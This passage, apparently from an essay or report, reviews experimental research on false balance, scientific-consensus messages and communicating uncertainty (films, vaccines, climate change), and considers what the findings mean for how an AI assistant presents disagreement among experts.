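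The last mechanism is dilution, in which useless information weakens the effect of useful information even when the two don't conflict. If dilution were the whole explanation, any pair of comments would make readers worse at telling good films from mediocre ones. As a test of this, one group in the second film study read excerpts from two typical, middling reviews instead of the two extremes. Koehler considers dilution less likely because these excerpts did not have that effect, while the conflicting ones did.

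This is weak evidence against it. The group with typical reviews fell between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. In the third study, that group again did not differ significantly from the control group (p = 0.097) or the balance group (p = 0.092). Two extra comments of any kind may have caused some of the damage, and the conflict between them the rest.

The explanations suggest different remedies. If readers overlook how the comments were chosen, an assistant might explain the selection, but Koehler's participants already knew that one comment came from each side and were affected anyway. If a feeling of conflict misleads readers, the assistant might help more by saying what the two experts disagree about, particularly when the dissenter concedes most of the point. If extra text dilutes the figure, the answer should be shorter.

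### Vaccines and climate change

Few people care much about the consensus on an unnamed film or on taxi fares. An assistant's choice of format is more likely to have consequences on topics like vaccines and climate change, on which many people already have firm views.

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One article gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one only claims against it, one only claims for it, and one was about an unrelated topic. People who read the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

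The same two researchers ran a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, reported in *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013). Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and thought experts were less certain too. They were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. For most undergraduates that decision is far off, so their stated intentions are a weak guide to how many children would miss a vaccine.

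In the first experiment, Dixon and Clarke also tested whether the balanced article makes people less sure about vaccines by making them think that experts are divided. Their data were consistent with this explanation. But they randomly assigned only the articles, not the beliefs about experts, so the evidence that those beliefs make people less sure about vaccines is correlational. People who became less sure for some other reason, such as a frightening claim in the article, might then have concluded that experts must be unsure as well.

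The vaccine experiments differ from Koehler's design in a more basic way. A balanced article about vaccines contains claims that a one-sided article leaves out, and readers had no count of expert opinion to weigh against those claims. Many probably had little idea what experts thought. If so, it was fairly reasonable to infer a dispute from two opposing claims. The experiments show what happens when a two-sided account is most of what a reader has to go on. An AI answer that gives the arguments for and against without indicating how much support each side has would put a user in much the same position.

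Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, measured the effect for climate change. Their sample of 714 people roughly matched the US population in age, gender and income. One group of 145 read a made-up news article in which some scientists presented research showing that humans are warming the climate, while others rejected it and offered alternative explanations. A control group of 142 read no such article. Both groups then used a slider to estimate the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming.

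On average, the control group put the consensus among climate scientists at 68.9%, and the group that read the article put it at 63.5%. The true figure is about 97%, so the control group's estimate was already 28 percentage points too low, and the article added about five points to the error. Most of the error was evidently there before people read the article, perhaps from years of earlier coverage. Even if an assistant avoided false balance perfectly, its users would still start out thinking that about a third of climate scientists dissent.

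The five-point drop is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.046). People who read the article also had to pass an extra attention check, so the two groups may have differed slightly in how carefully they read. But the drop is in the same direction as the vaccine results. It was also larger among people who strongly support free markets, who were already less inclined to accept the climate science. Averages can therefore understate the effect of a two-sided article on the readers most receptive to its second side.

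Cook and colleagues call perceived consensus a "gateway belief", meaning that changing what people think experts believe changes their own beliefs and the policies they support. In their own experiment, the article had no statistically significant effect on either of these later outcomes. Average acceptance of human-caused warming fell from 3.40 to 3.25 on a rating scale, and support for climate policy fell from 3.55 to 3.50. With about 145 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed real effects of that size. The experiment is decent evidence that false balance changes what people think scientists believe, but very little evidence either way on whether it changes people's own views about the climate.

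The vaccine and climate experiments don't show how much of the effect comes from the two-sided format and how much from hearing the minority claim at all. Imundo (2021), working with the psychologist David Rapp, examined this in three experiments on climate change. Some participants saw a contrarian view alone, and others saw it with the view that most experts hold. The contrarian view lowered perceived consensus even when it appeared with the mainstream view. Showing a statement about the broader consensus afterwards prevented this. So a fringe claim in an AI answer may still do harm when a scientist's rebuttal appears next to it.

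It also made no difference whether the contrarian had relevant expertise. This is odd if readers are reasoning carefully, because a politician's dismissal of climate change is hardly evidence that climate scientists disagree with each other. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), an account of the same experiments, gives "climate change is not a problem" as an example of the contrarian statements. Someone could accept every finding of climate science and still say that if they cared little about the consequences. Readers seem to have treated a remark that need not contradict the scientists as a sign that the scientists were divided. These results suggest that when an assistant accurately writes "some people dispute this", users may not distinguish "some people" from "some experts".

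### When a second side does no harm

Other experiments found no harm from adding disagreement, or found effects that depended on the topic. In the earliest, *Testing Public (Un)Certainty of Science* (Corbett and Durfee, 2004), 209 University of Utah students each read one of four versions of a news story about a study that found part of the Antarctic ice sheet was thickening. The basic version reported only that study. Another added scientists who disagreed with it, a third added a paragraph of context about other research and the general agreement on warming, and a fourth added both. Students then rated how certain global warming was according to the story, from 1 to 6.

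| Version of the story | Average certainty (1 to 6) |
|---|---|
| Thickening ice only | 2.7 |
| With scientists who disagreed | 3.1 |
| With disagreement and context | 3.7 |
| With context only | 4.1 |

Corbett and Durfee conclude that controversy made readers less certain, but that is true only in comparison with the version that had context. Compared with the basic story, disagreement left readers slightly more certain, though not significantly so. This is probably because the second side was the mainstream one. The story reported a surprising result, thickening ice, which seemed to count against warming. The scientist who disagreed, an invented researcher at the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, objected that most of the data pointed the other way.

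The experiment therefore doesn't test false balance as the vaccine and climate experiments did. It suggests that whether a second side misleads readers depends on how close the first side was to expert opinion. A user who asks an assistant to summarise a single study said to overturn everything is starting with an outlier, so telling them that other scientists dispute it would probably improve their picture of expert opinion. The students rated what the story conveyed, not what they believed about climate scientists, so any effect on their beliefs is an inference.

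Jensen and Hurley (2012), in *Conflicting stories about public scientific controversies*, presented the two sides in separate articles. Their 242 students read about either dioxin (a toxic pollutant) in sewage sludge or the return of grey wolves to populated areas. Each student read one article, two that agreed, or two that conflicted. According to Koehler's summary, conflicting articles made readers see more uncertainty on one topic and less on the other.

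The effect on trust also depended on the topic. Students who saw more uncertainty about dioxin rated scientists as more credible, while those who saw more uncertainty about wolves rated them as less credible. Perhaps people expect doubt about a pollutant and find it honest, but expect biologists to know what wolves do. Jensen and Hurley suggest more generally that people welcome uncertainty in some situations and reject it in others, but two topics are too few to show which.

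*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) is the best overview of the wider literature, covering 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants, although it reports the dioxin and wolf results on credibility the wrong way round. It sorts expressions of uncertainty into four kinds: gaps in knowledge, numerical ranges and probabilities, the general point that science may change, and disagreement among experts or studies. Disagreement accounts for most of the negative effects. Of the about thirty publications that tested it, seventeen reported a negative effect. Ranges and probabilities mostly had positive effects or none, although in one set of experiments, published in 1995, they made the source seem more trustworthy but less expert.

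This is a weaker reason than it seems to prefer "between 7 and 15 centimetres" to "experts disagree about how much". Gustafson and Rice call an effect negative if people believed the message less, trusted its source less or were less inclined to follow it, whether or not their beliefs became less accurate. One of the seventeen was an experiment with 1,474 people on conflicting advice about mammograms, and some of that conflict is real. If a woman of 42 becomes less convinced that she must have a mammogram after learning that expert bodies weigh the harms differently, her view may have improved. Counting her reaction as negative makes sense for a health campaign, but not for an assistant, which is supposed to inform her.

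The review's conclusion that disagreement never had a positive effect is also slightly too strong. Its table includes an experiment on electromagnetic fields in which people who read about disagreement rated the state of scientific knowledge more highly. One exception doesn't change the overall pattern, but publication bias may have made that pattern look more consistent than it is. The review includes many experiments with no significant effect, which is some reassurance.

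The effects also varied by topic and reader. In their own experiment with 2,214 people, Gustafson and Rice found some negative effects of disagreement about climate change, but none for labels on genetically modified food or hazards from machinery. Their review also describes an experiment in which reading about scientific disagreement over vaccine safety made people who already supported vaccines more supportive and people who opposed them less supportive. In such a case, the average effect could be close to zero even though readers moved further apart, and reporting only the average in a test of a controversy flag would hide this.

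In newer work on climate change, *The gateway (mis)belief model* argues that drawing attention to dissent can weaken public support for action even when scientific agreement is high. It cites an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) in which people told that 80% of scientists agreed were less supportive of environmental policies than people told that 98% did. Gustafson and Rice describe the same experiment differently. They say higher agreement raised support only among people who already trusted scientists and lowered it among those who did not, perhaps because near-unanimity looked like collusion to that second group.

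Either way, that experiment is about the size of a minority, not about giving it equal space. If 80% of experts really do agree, readers who respond to that figure are doing what a good flag should help them do. Readers are misled if 98% agree and quoting two experts leaves them thinking the figure is about 80%.

### After many two-sided answers

Most of these experiments tested one article or one issue. An assistant's user may read hundreds of answers, and if most of them end with two opposing views, the user might form an impression of experts in general as well as of each question. The most direct evidence on this comes from Koehler's third film study. After participants had gone through ten films, he asked them how much the critics had generally agreed with one another.

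People who saw only the tables rated the critics' overall agreement at 3.63 on average, with higher numbers meaning more agreement. People who also read the two extreme excerpts for each film rated it at 2.53, even though both groups saw the same tables and so the same level of disagreement. The difference is a little over one standard deviation, nearly twice the excerpts' effect on people's estimates for individual films.

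The third group read two middling reviews of each film, and their average rating was 4.48, well above that of people who saw only the tables. Critics were divided on half of these films, but readers who saw two similar opinions every time came away thinking that critics mostly agree. An assistant that always backs its answer with two sources on the same side could mislead users in the same way. Over many answers to open questions, they would come to expect more agreement than there is.

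Part of the drop to 2.53 may reflect a reasonable reading of the question. One statement participants rated was that the reviews of a movie often disagreed with one another. People in the balance group had just read and rated twenty excerpts chosen to disagree, so they had good reason to accept it. They may have been describing those excerpts rather than critics in general. They were also only slightly less certain than the control group about judging the films from the reviews, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.064).

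Koehler did not ask about an eleventh film, or about critics or experts in another field, so it isn't clear that the impression would carry over to a new question. His participants also saw all ten films within about five minutes. Someone who uses an assistant for a year sees far more answers, but they are spread out and mixed with news, conversation and work, so the impression might fade between them. It might also build up, since the answers all come from one source in a similar format. If it does, a standard two-sided ending could do more harm through repetition than in any single answer.

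## Whether stating the weight of evidence corrects the picture

An assistant that presents both sides in an answer can still try to show that one has stronger evidence. It can state how expert opinion divides, quote more people on the stronger side, warn readers beforehand that equal space doesn't mean equal evidence, or rebut the weaker side's argument. Researchers have tested each of these methods with news articles or mock television debates, and have also tested statements of consensus alone in short survey messages. None of these experiments used AI answers, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to them.

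### Telling readers where experts stand

The experiment by Cook and colleagues, in which a made-up climate article lowered perceived consensus by about five points, also tested a remedy. Before seeing the article, another 142 people read a short text about several studies that found 97% agreement among climate scientists. After reading both, they estimated the consensus at 86.1% on average, compared with 63.5% among people who read only the article.

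The text therefore did far more than offset the article. The true figure is about 97%, and the average estimate was 33 points too low among people who read only the article and 11 points too low among those who read the text first. Still, 11 points is a large error for people who had just read the correct figure. Some may not have believed it, or settled on a number between that figure and their earlier guess.

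In Imundo and Rapp's experiments, a weight-of-evidence statement at the end protected both readers' own belief in climate change and their perception of consensus, and in some cases both went up. Northwestern University's account of the work is slightly more cautious, describing the contrarian's influence as weaker rather than gone.

Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, also found that describing how experts divide between two competing claims removed some of the uncertainty that readers otherwise took from lopsided disputes. One of the researchers, Dunwoody, had proposed weight-of-evidence reporting a decade earlier. For vaccines, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, cite two 2015 papers by Clarke and colleagues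 as evidence that such statements in newspaper articles can limit the damage that misleading reports do to readers' beliefs.

### Reducing the harm and removing it

Most of the apparent conflict between these results and Koehler's arises because the studies made different comparisons. Everyone in Koehler's economics study saw the exact percentages, and those who also read one comment from each side perceived less agreement on the high-consensus statements. He therefore measured how much opposing comments lower perceived agreement among readers who already have the figures. Cook and colleagues compared readers who had the figure with readers who didn't, so they measured how much the figure raises perceived agreement. Both results could hold if, for example, a figure raised perceived agreement by twenty points and opposing comments then lowered it by five.

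An experiment can show whether a statement removes the harm only if one group sees the statement without the opposing view. Cook and colleagues had no such group. If their 97% text alone would have produced an average of 91%, the article still lowered the average by about five points, as it did without the text.

*The gateway (mis)belief model* comes closest to filling the gap. It reanalyses two experiments on a petition claiming that more than 31,000 American scientists reject human-caused climate change. In the smaller experiment, 207 people saw a pie chart of the 97% scientific consensus, and about half of them saw the petition a week later. In the larger one, 755 people saw either the petition or a neutral word puzzle, without seeing the chart first. The table shows each group's average estimate of the consensus, in per cent.

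| Experiment | Neither | Opposing view only | 97% figure only | Figure, then opposing view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues, two-sided article | 68.9 | 63.5 | not tested | 86.1 |
| *The gateway (mis)belief model*, petition after chart | not tested | not tested | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| *The gateway (mis)belief model*, petition alone | 72.4 | 63.1 | not compared | not compared |

The petition caused a drop of about seven points among people who had seen the chart and about nine among people who hadn't. The samples differed and a week passed between the chart and the petition, so the gap between seven and nine means little. But the chart clearly didn't prevent the drop. It seems to have raised people's starting level, and those who saw it ended up better informed than those who never did.

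Order, another difference between the studies, seems to matter little. A statement helped whether it came before or after the opposing view, and Koehler found no effect of order on perceived agreement. Vividness could matter more, because Koehler's readers saw a row of percentages alongside comments from two economists, and the comments may have been easier to remember. This is a guess, since none of these experiments varied vividness alone.

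Part of the conflict may also come from comparing different outcome measures. Cook and colleagues asked for the percentage of climate scientists who agree, while Koehler used a broader measure of agreement. The closest equivalent to the percentage question in Koehler's study was a prediction about 20 further economists, and the harm from the comments was not statistically significant on that measure.

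A statement of consensus is probably least effective when the opposing view directly disputes that the consensus exists. The petition does this by claiming that scientists are divided and citing a large number of signatories, whereas a two-sided article only implies division. Cook and colleagues report that in an earlier study, *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, the same petition cancelled the benefit of a consensus message. They also give the facts that an assistant would need if a user brought up the petition. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in science could sign it, the signatories are about 0.3% of the 10.6 million people who have graduated in science in the United States since 1970–71, and more than 99% of the signatories have no expertise in climate science. If the assistant only repeated "97% of climate scientists agree", the user would have two numbers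 and no way to choose between them.

### Forewarning, extra speakers and rebuttal

Cook and colleagues also tested a forewarning. Before the climate article, one group read how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to confuse the public about how far scientists agreed. These readers then estimated the climate consensus at 70.0%, about the same as people who never saw the article. The forewarning seems to have prevented the article's harm, but it did not correct the much larger error people already had, since it gave no information about how many climate scientists agree. Adding the forewarning to the 97% text worked no better than the text alone (83.9% against 86.1%).

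Answers also varied more among people who read the forewarning (standard deviation 27.9 points) than among those who read only the article (21.8). Some readers may have concluded that the contrarians were staging a dispute, while others became suspicious of everyone. The forewarning did lower trust in contrarian scientists, which is reasonable when an industry has staged a dispute but unfair to an honest dissenter on an open question.

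Schmid and colleagues tested a milder forewarning in three laboratory experiments with 887 participants, nearly all students at German universities. Participants read about dysomeria, an invented disease, and learned that health authorities recommended a vaccine against it. They then watched a mock television debate in which an opponent of the vaccine questioned its safety and the honesty of the authorities. Before and after the debate, participants rated their attitude to the vaccine and their intention to get it. The second and third experiments also measured confidence in the authorities and in the vaccine's safety and effectiveness.

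The forewarning explained false balance and said the coming debate might contain it. It didn't say whether this debate did, or which side had the evidence. The comparison group read a notice about data protection instead. Some participants saw an advocate of vaccination rebut the opponent's two claims, while others saw the advocates stay silent. Viewers changed their answers by different amounts, and the table gives the share of that variation that each measure accounted for after setting aside the other factors (partial eta squared).

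| Outcome | Forewarning, experiment 2 | Forewarning, experiment 3 | Rebuttal, experiment 2 | Rebuttal, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the vaccine | 1.9% | 0.3% (not significant) | 5.9% | 11.6% |
| Intention to get it | 3.7% | 1.8% | 7.8% | 12.9% |
| Confidence in it | 2.7% | 2.2% | 10.8% | 15.4% |

Forewarning reduced the harm a little and rebuttal reduced it considerably more, but on average viewers still ended the debate less favourable to the vaccine than they began. There was no sign that forewarning worked only with a rebuttal or only without one, so an answer could reasonably include both. The researchers had not registered their prediction about forewarning before the second experiment, but they did before the third, where it held for two of the three outcomes, which makes a fluke unlikely. Some participants may have guessed the purpose of the forewarning and adjusted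 their answers to fit. Schmid and colleagues argue that this is rare in survey experiments, which is a reasonable argument but not conclusive.

Simply placing the mainstream view next to the minority one did not protect readers in Imundo and Rapp's experiments. The advocate in the debate instead gave a rebuttal, replying to the specific claims viewers had just heard. For the carbon tax, an assistant could do this by pointing out that the dissenting economist never argued that fuel-economy rules were cheaper.

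The remaining strategy was to put more people on the stronger side. Some viewers saw three advocates facing three opponents, and others saw five facing one, with the sides marked in different colours. In the first two experiments, only one person from each side spoke, so the others only showed how many people were on each side. In the third, everyone spoke and divided the same arguments between them. The ratio had no significant overall effect on any outcome in any of the experiments. There were signs in the first experiment that a majority might help when an advocate gave a rebuttal, but this was weak evidence from only 101 participants, and neither larger experiment confirmed it.

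At least 80% of participants in the two larger experiments could recall how many people sat on each side, so most viewers had noticed the ratio. Five to one may be too weak a signal, because it suggests 83% agreement, well short of the near-unanimity on most settled questions. The advocates may also have looked like one source, because they all worked for the same agency. Schmid and colleagues doubt both explanations, because in another study a four-to-one ratio of statements did raise confidence in the majority's position, and several sources persuaded people more than a single source did, even when they all relied on the same original.

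The experiments measured viewers' attitudes and intentions, but not their estimates of what share of experts supported the vaccine. Seeing five speakers might have raised those estimates without changing what viewers intended to do. The results are therefore good evidence that a crowd of experts is unlikely to change minds about a vaccine, but they don't show whether it corrects perceived consensus. This question matters less for an AI assistant, because stating the actual proportion takes fewer words than quoting five experts.

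In these experiments the minority side never deserved equal weight, so they can't show what a forewarning does on an open question. When the two sides are comparable, a hint of false balance could lead readers to dismiss one of them. A second experiment by Cook and colleagues gives a small reason for concern. People who read a warning about fake experts, and then saw nothing misleading, put the climate consensus at 50.4%, against 54.5% for people who read nothing, though that difference could easily be chance. Researchers have measured the forewarning's effect only where one side deserved less weight, so their results may not hold for an assistant that attaches the same forewarning to every two-sided answer.

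### Consensus messages with no opposing view

Far more experiments have tested a statement of consensus by itself, usually a sentence such as "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening". *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. On average, reading one message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. The effects were very similar for climate change and genetically modified food, but there were too few vaccine experiments to draw a conclusion about vaccination.

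Most of the earlier work came from the United States. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, ran the same experiment with 10,527 people on six continents. Telling participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised belief that the climate is changing by 0.06 and belief that humans are the main cause by 0.10. The study found no clear evidence that the message increased support for public action.

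These participants were better informed than most people. They came from online convenience samples, 68% had a university degree, and before the message they underestimated the consensus by only about 12 points. The message changed estimates more among people who started with lower ones, so it might have a larger effect on the general public. People who distrusted climate scientists or leaned to the right also changed their estimates at least as much as others, apparently because their initial estimates were further off. This is some evidence that a consensus figure doesn't backfire among sceptics, at least in its effect on perceived consensus.

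A second version of the message added that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. It raised people's estimates of that percentage, but was no better than the 97% message at increasing their own belief that climate change is a crisis, their worry or their support for action. People's guesses were already fairly close to 88%, so there was little to correct. Calling something a crisis is also partly a judgement about how much its consequences matter, and readers have less reason to defer to scientists on that.

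The effect on perceived consensus can last at least a week. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, told Polish adults that 97% of medical scientists consider COVID-19 vaccines safe. Compared with a similar statement about brushing teeth, this raised people's estimates of the consensus by nearly 10 points immediately and about 7 points a week later.

Another group in the same experiment read that there was a lot of information about the vaccines and that public opinion was divided, but that 97% of medical scientists consider them safe. This message closely resembled a controversy flag with a weight-of-evidence statement attached. The group's estimates rose by 9 points, about the same as with the plain message. So an assistant can probably acknowledge a public dispute without weakening the correction, provided it also says at the same time that the experts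 are not divided. Czarnek and Kossowska had hoped that acknowledging the dispute would also make people less defensive and so change their attitudes, but they found no consistent effect on attitudes and didn't measure defensiveness in this experiment.

All these messages gave high figures, but low figures also change estimates. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, a message reporting high agreement raised the average estimate from about 79% to 92%, and one reporting relatively low agreement lowered it from 79% to 67%. Readers apparently follow the number by about the same amount in either direction. This helps when experts really are divided, but it also means that if an assistant invents a percentage or takes one from a poor survey, it can mislead users about as effectively as a correct figure would inform them.

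### Whether perceived consensus changes belief

In the gateway belief model, a consensus message first changes perceived consensus. This changes people's beliefs and worry about the issue, which in turn increases their support for action. Researchers broadly agree on the first step but dispute the later ones.

In a survey of 699 Polish adults, Czarnek and Kossowska found that people who thought that more medical scientists considered COVID-19 vaccines safe worried much less about them (a correlation of −0.70). But trust in scientists was about as strongly related to both perceived agreement and worry. People who trust scientists may assume that scientists agree and also feel safe with the vaccine, without one causing the other.

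Their experiment allows a rough check. In the survey, people whose estimates of the consensus were 10 points higher tended to score about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale of worry. If perceived consensus caused all of that difference, the plain message, which raised estimates by nearly 10 points, should have reduced worry by about 0.3 points. Its readers differed from the control group by about 0.05 points, both immediately and a week later, and the difference was not statistically significant. A study of this size would have easily detected an effect of 0.3. Two of Czarnek and Kossowska's twelve attitude comparisons were significant, but they didn't fit the theory or each other.

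One objection is that people who have just reported their attitudes may stick to them when asked again. In a third study, with 1,051 people, about half answered the attitude questions only after the message. The message again raised perceived consensus but had no significant effect on attitudes or intentions to get vaccinated.

An older experiment was more encouraging. Van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015), in *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, assigned 206 American adults to a control group or one of three consensus messages, and concluded that the messages increased support. The four groups had only about fifty people each. According to one message, 90% of medical scientists consider vaccines safe and think vaccination should be compulsory. This combines a finding with a policy, so a reader who became more supportive might have been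 responding to either.

For climate change, the argument began when a 2015 study by van der Linden and three colleagues reported that a consensus message increased key beliefs and, in turn, support for public action. Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed the data and objected that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in either their beliefs or their support. He argued that a badly specified statistical model had hidden this.

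To estimate the indirect effect of a message, researchers multiply its effect on perceived consensus by the relationship between perceived consensus and belief. Randomisation guarantees a causal estimate only for the first. If trust in scientists drives much of the second, the product can be large even when the message changed nobody's mind about the climate. Landrum and Slater note that van der Linden and colleagues have replied to Kahan, and that other researchers who accept van der Linden's model tried to extend it and failed to reproduce its results.

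*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found that consensus messages increased belief in climate change, belief that humans cause it, worry and support for action. The 27-country experiment, by contrast, found no clear direct effect on support. Part of the disagreement is about which effect to count. In that experiment, Većkalov and colleagues compared the final answers of people who had and hadn't seen the message, while the meta-analysis estimated a chain of effects. Estimating a chain can detect a small effect that a simple comparison misses, but only if the links are causal.

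Results from outside the usual samples are mostly less favourable. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested six ways of preparing people for misleading claims, including a consensus message, and none measurably raised belief in climate change. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites two German studies in which consensus messages improved estimates of the consensus but had no significant effect on other climate attitudes. Belief in climate change was already high in the 12 countries and is high in Germany, which left less room for an increase.

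The petition experiments tested whether lowering perceived consensus also lowers belief. In the larger one, the petition lowered perceived consensus by nine points and slightly lowered belief in climate change. But people whose estimates of the consensus fell further did not show significantly larger falls in belief. When the results were pooled with those of two other studies, changes in perceived consensus were weakly related to changes in belief that humans are causing climate change, and not significantly related to changes in belief that the climate is changing. The petition may have lowered belief partly in another way, since a list of 31,000 names also suggests that something is wrong with the science.

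The averages from van Stekelenburg and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much perceived consensus affects belief. If a message changes belief only by changing perceived consensus, we can divide its effect on belief (0.12) by its effect on perceived consensus (0.55). Raising perceived consensus by one standard deviation would then raise belief by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the message also persuades people in other ways, for example by reminding them that the topic is serious, the true effect of perceived consensus is smaller. The estimate is well above zero but far below what the survey correlations suggest.

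A small effect is also roughly what we should expect from sensible readers. Someone who guessed that 85% of climate scientists agree and then learns that 97% do has moved from "the great majority" to "nearly all", which gives them little reason to change their mind about the climate. People who started much lower had more reason to. In the 27-country experiment, the message had a larger effect on belief that the climate is changing among people with lower initial estimates, as the gateway model predicts, but the same pattern did not appear for belief in human causation, worry or support for action.

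A consensus figure can also change readers' opinion of the scientists. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, in *Learning from and about scientists*, conclude that consensus messages shape perceptions of climate scientists as well as of climate change. A reader who already suspects groupthink might believe that 97% of scientists agree, take this as a sign of groupthink, and remain unconvinced about the climate. More precise figures won't help that reader, who needs to know how the scientists reached their conclusion.

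## What readers lose when real disagreement is left out

A consensus figure helps users only when experts largely agree. On a divided question such as the minimum wage, an assistant may give only the answer it finds more convincing. Leaving out the dispute makes the answer shorter and easier to act on, but users could then overestimate how much experts agree, and they may feel misled if the answer later turns out to be wrong.

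### What users infer from silence

If an assistant answers "yes, it costs jobs", a user may assume that most economists would say the same, when only 38% of the panel did. A user who took the flat answer to mean 90% agreement would be off by 52 percentage points. That is a larger error than believing economists are evenly split on the carbon tax, which would be off by 43 points. There is little experimental evidence that users make this inference, but Koehler's film studies suggest something similar. People who read two similar reviews of every film overestimated how much critics agreed.

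The inference also becomes more reasonable as an assistant gets better at flagging. Of the hundred questions from earlier, seventy are settled and thirty are open. If the assistant never flags anything, a user who knows this mix should be 70% confident that a question is settled. If it flags twenty of the open questions and none of the settled ones, eighty answers have no flag. Seventy of those are about settled questions, so the user should be 87.5% confident that an unflagged question is settled. Users are better informed overall, but on the ten open questions the assistant missed, they are further from the truth than if it had never flagged anything. A designer who adds flags for some topics therefore also changes what users infer from answers on other topics.

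### When contrary news follows a confident claim

Several experiments have tested whether overconfidence reduces trust later, mostly using messages about COVID-19 vaccines. In November 2020, before most people had heard how well the vaccines worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). In the confident version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and said it would allow the government to lift restrictions. In the cautious version, the representative gave a range of 50% to 70%, explained that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and said only that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Everyone then read that, a week later, the most reliable research put the figure nearer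 to 40%.

Immediately after the announcement, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to get the vaccine, so caution had not reduced trust or willingness. News of the contrary research then lowered both measures in both groups, but the drops were modestly larger among people who had heard the confident version (*d* = 0.34 for each measure). After setting aside other factors, the news accounted for 37% of the variation in trust, while the difference between the groups in how far trust fell accounted for only 3%. The gap in willingness after the news was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

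The cautious range was also wrong, since 40% lies well below it, yet the representative who gave it kept more trust. The explanation or the more modest promises may have helped more than the range did. The two announcements differed in all three ways, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, tested the effect of adding a range to an estimate. In December 2020, they gave 2,165 UK residents an estimate of either a hypothetical vaccine's effectiveness or its risk of serious side effects. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a range, and some saw a range with an explanation. They then gave an update that put the result at the bad end of the range. The ranges had almost no immediate negative effect, although the version with an explanation lowered perceived safety by 0.16 points on a seven-point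 scale, perhaps because it included the possibility that side effects could emerge later.

After the update on effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to get the vaccine than people who had seen only the single figure. The result for side effects was similar but not quite significant. That update raised the stated risk from 2 to 6 in 10,000, but 36% of those who had seen only the single figure still said the vaccine was about as safe as they had expected, possibly because both numbers looked tiny. Across the whole experiment, the updates lowered willingness by only 0.14 points on average, so there was little loss for a range to prevent.

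*When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reports a third experiment, which tested a complete reversal. Its 800 participants read a health authority's statement that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, then learned that new data showed a link. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Dries calls the setup very artificial and says it can't show whether more openness would have preserved trust during the pandemic.

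Results from other fields are mixed. Batteux and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who learned of a terrorist attack thought better of forecasters who had admitted uncertainty. They cite another, on geological forecasts, that found no such difference. In a third experiment they cite, investors lost trust in forecasters who had been too precise, but didn't withdraw their money.

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* reports the result closest to AI answers. In this small experiment, an artificial agent gave people advice that turned out to be wrong. People trusted the agent equally at first whether or not it stated its uncertainty, but after the error they trusted it more if it had stated its uncertainty. The experiment tested statements about the agent's own uncertainty, not about disagreement among experts.

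In all the vaccine experiments, the confident communicator left out the limits of the data. None tested someone who claimed that experts agreed when they didn't. A user who hears that economists agree and then reads one who dissents might lose more trust than the participants in those experiments did, because the assistant got a checkable fact wrong. Or the user might dismiss the dissent, since one economist proves little. It is therefore plausible that hiding disagreement reduces trust later, but the argument relies on an analogy with the vaccine experiments.

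Trust is also a doubtful goal in itself. In the interview, Dries cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that trust is valuable only when people place it in those who deserve it. An assistant that hedged every answer might keep its users' trust through many mistakes, as the representative with the wrong range did, without being more accurate. The better reason to disclose a real dispute is that the dispute exists and the user may need to know about it.

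### What candour costs

Communicators often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, some participants read only an estimate, for example that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the effects of the range and the verbal statement, in standard deviations, for the four online experiments combined.

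| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

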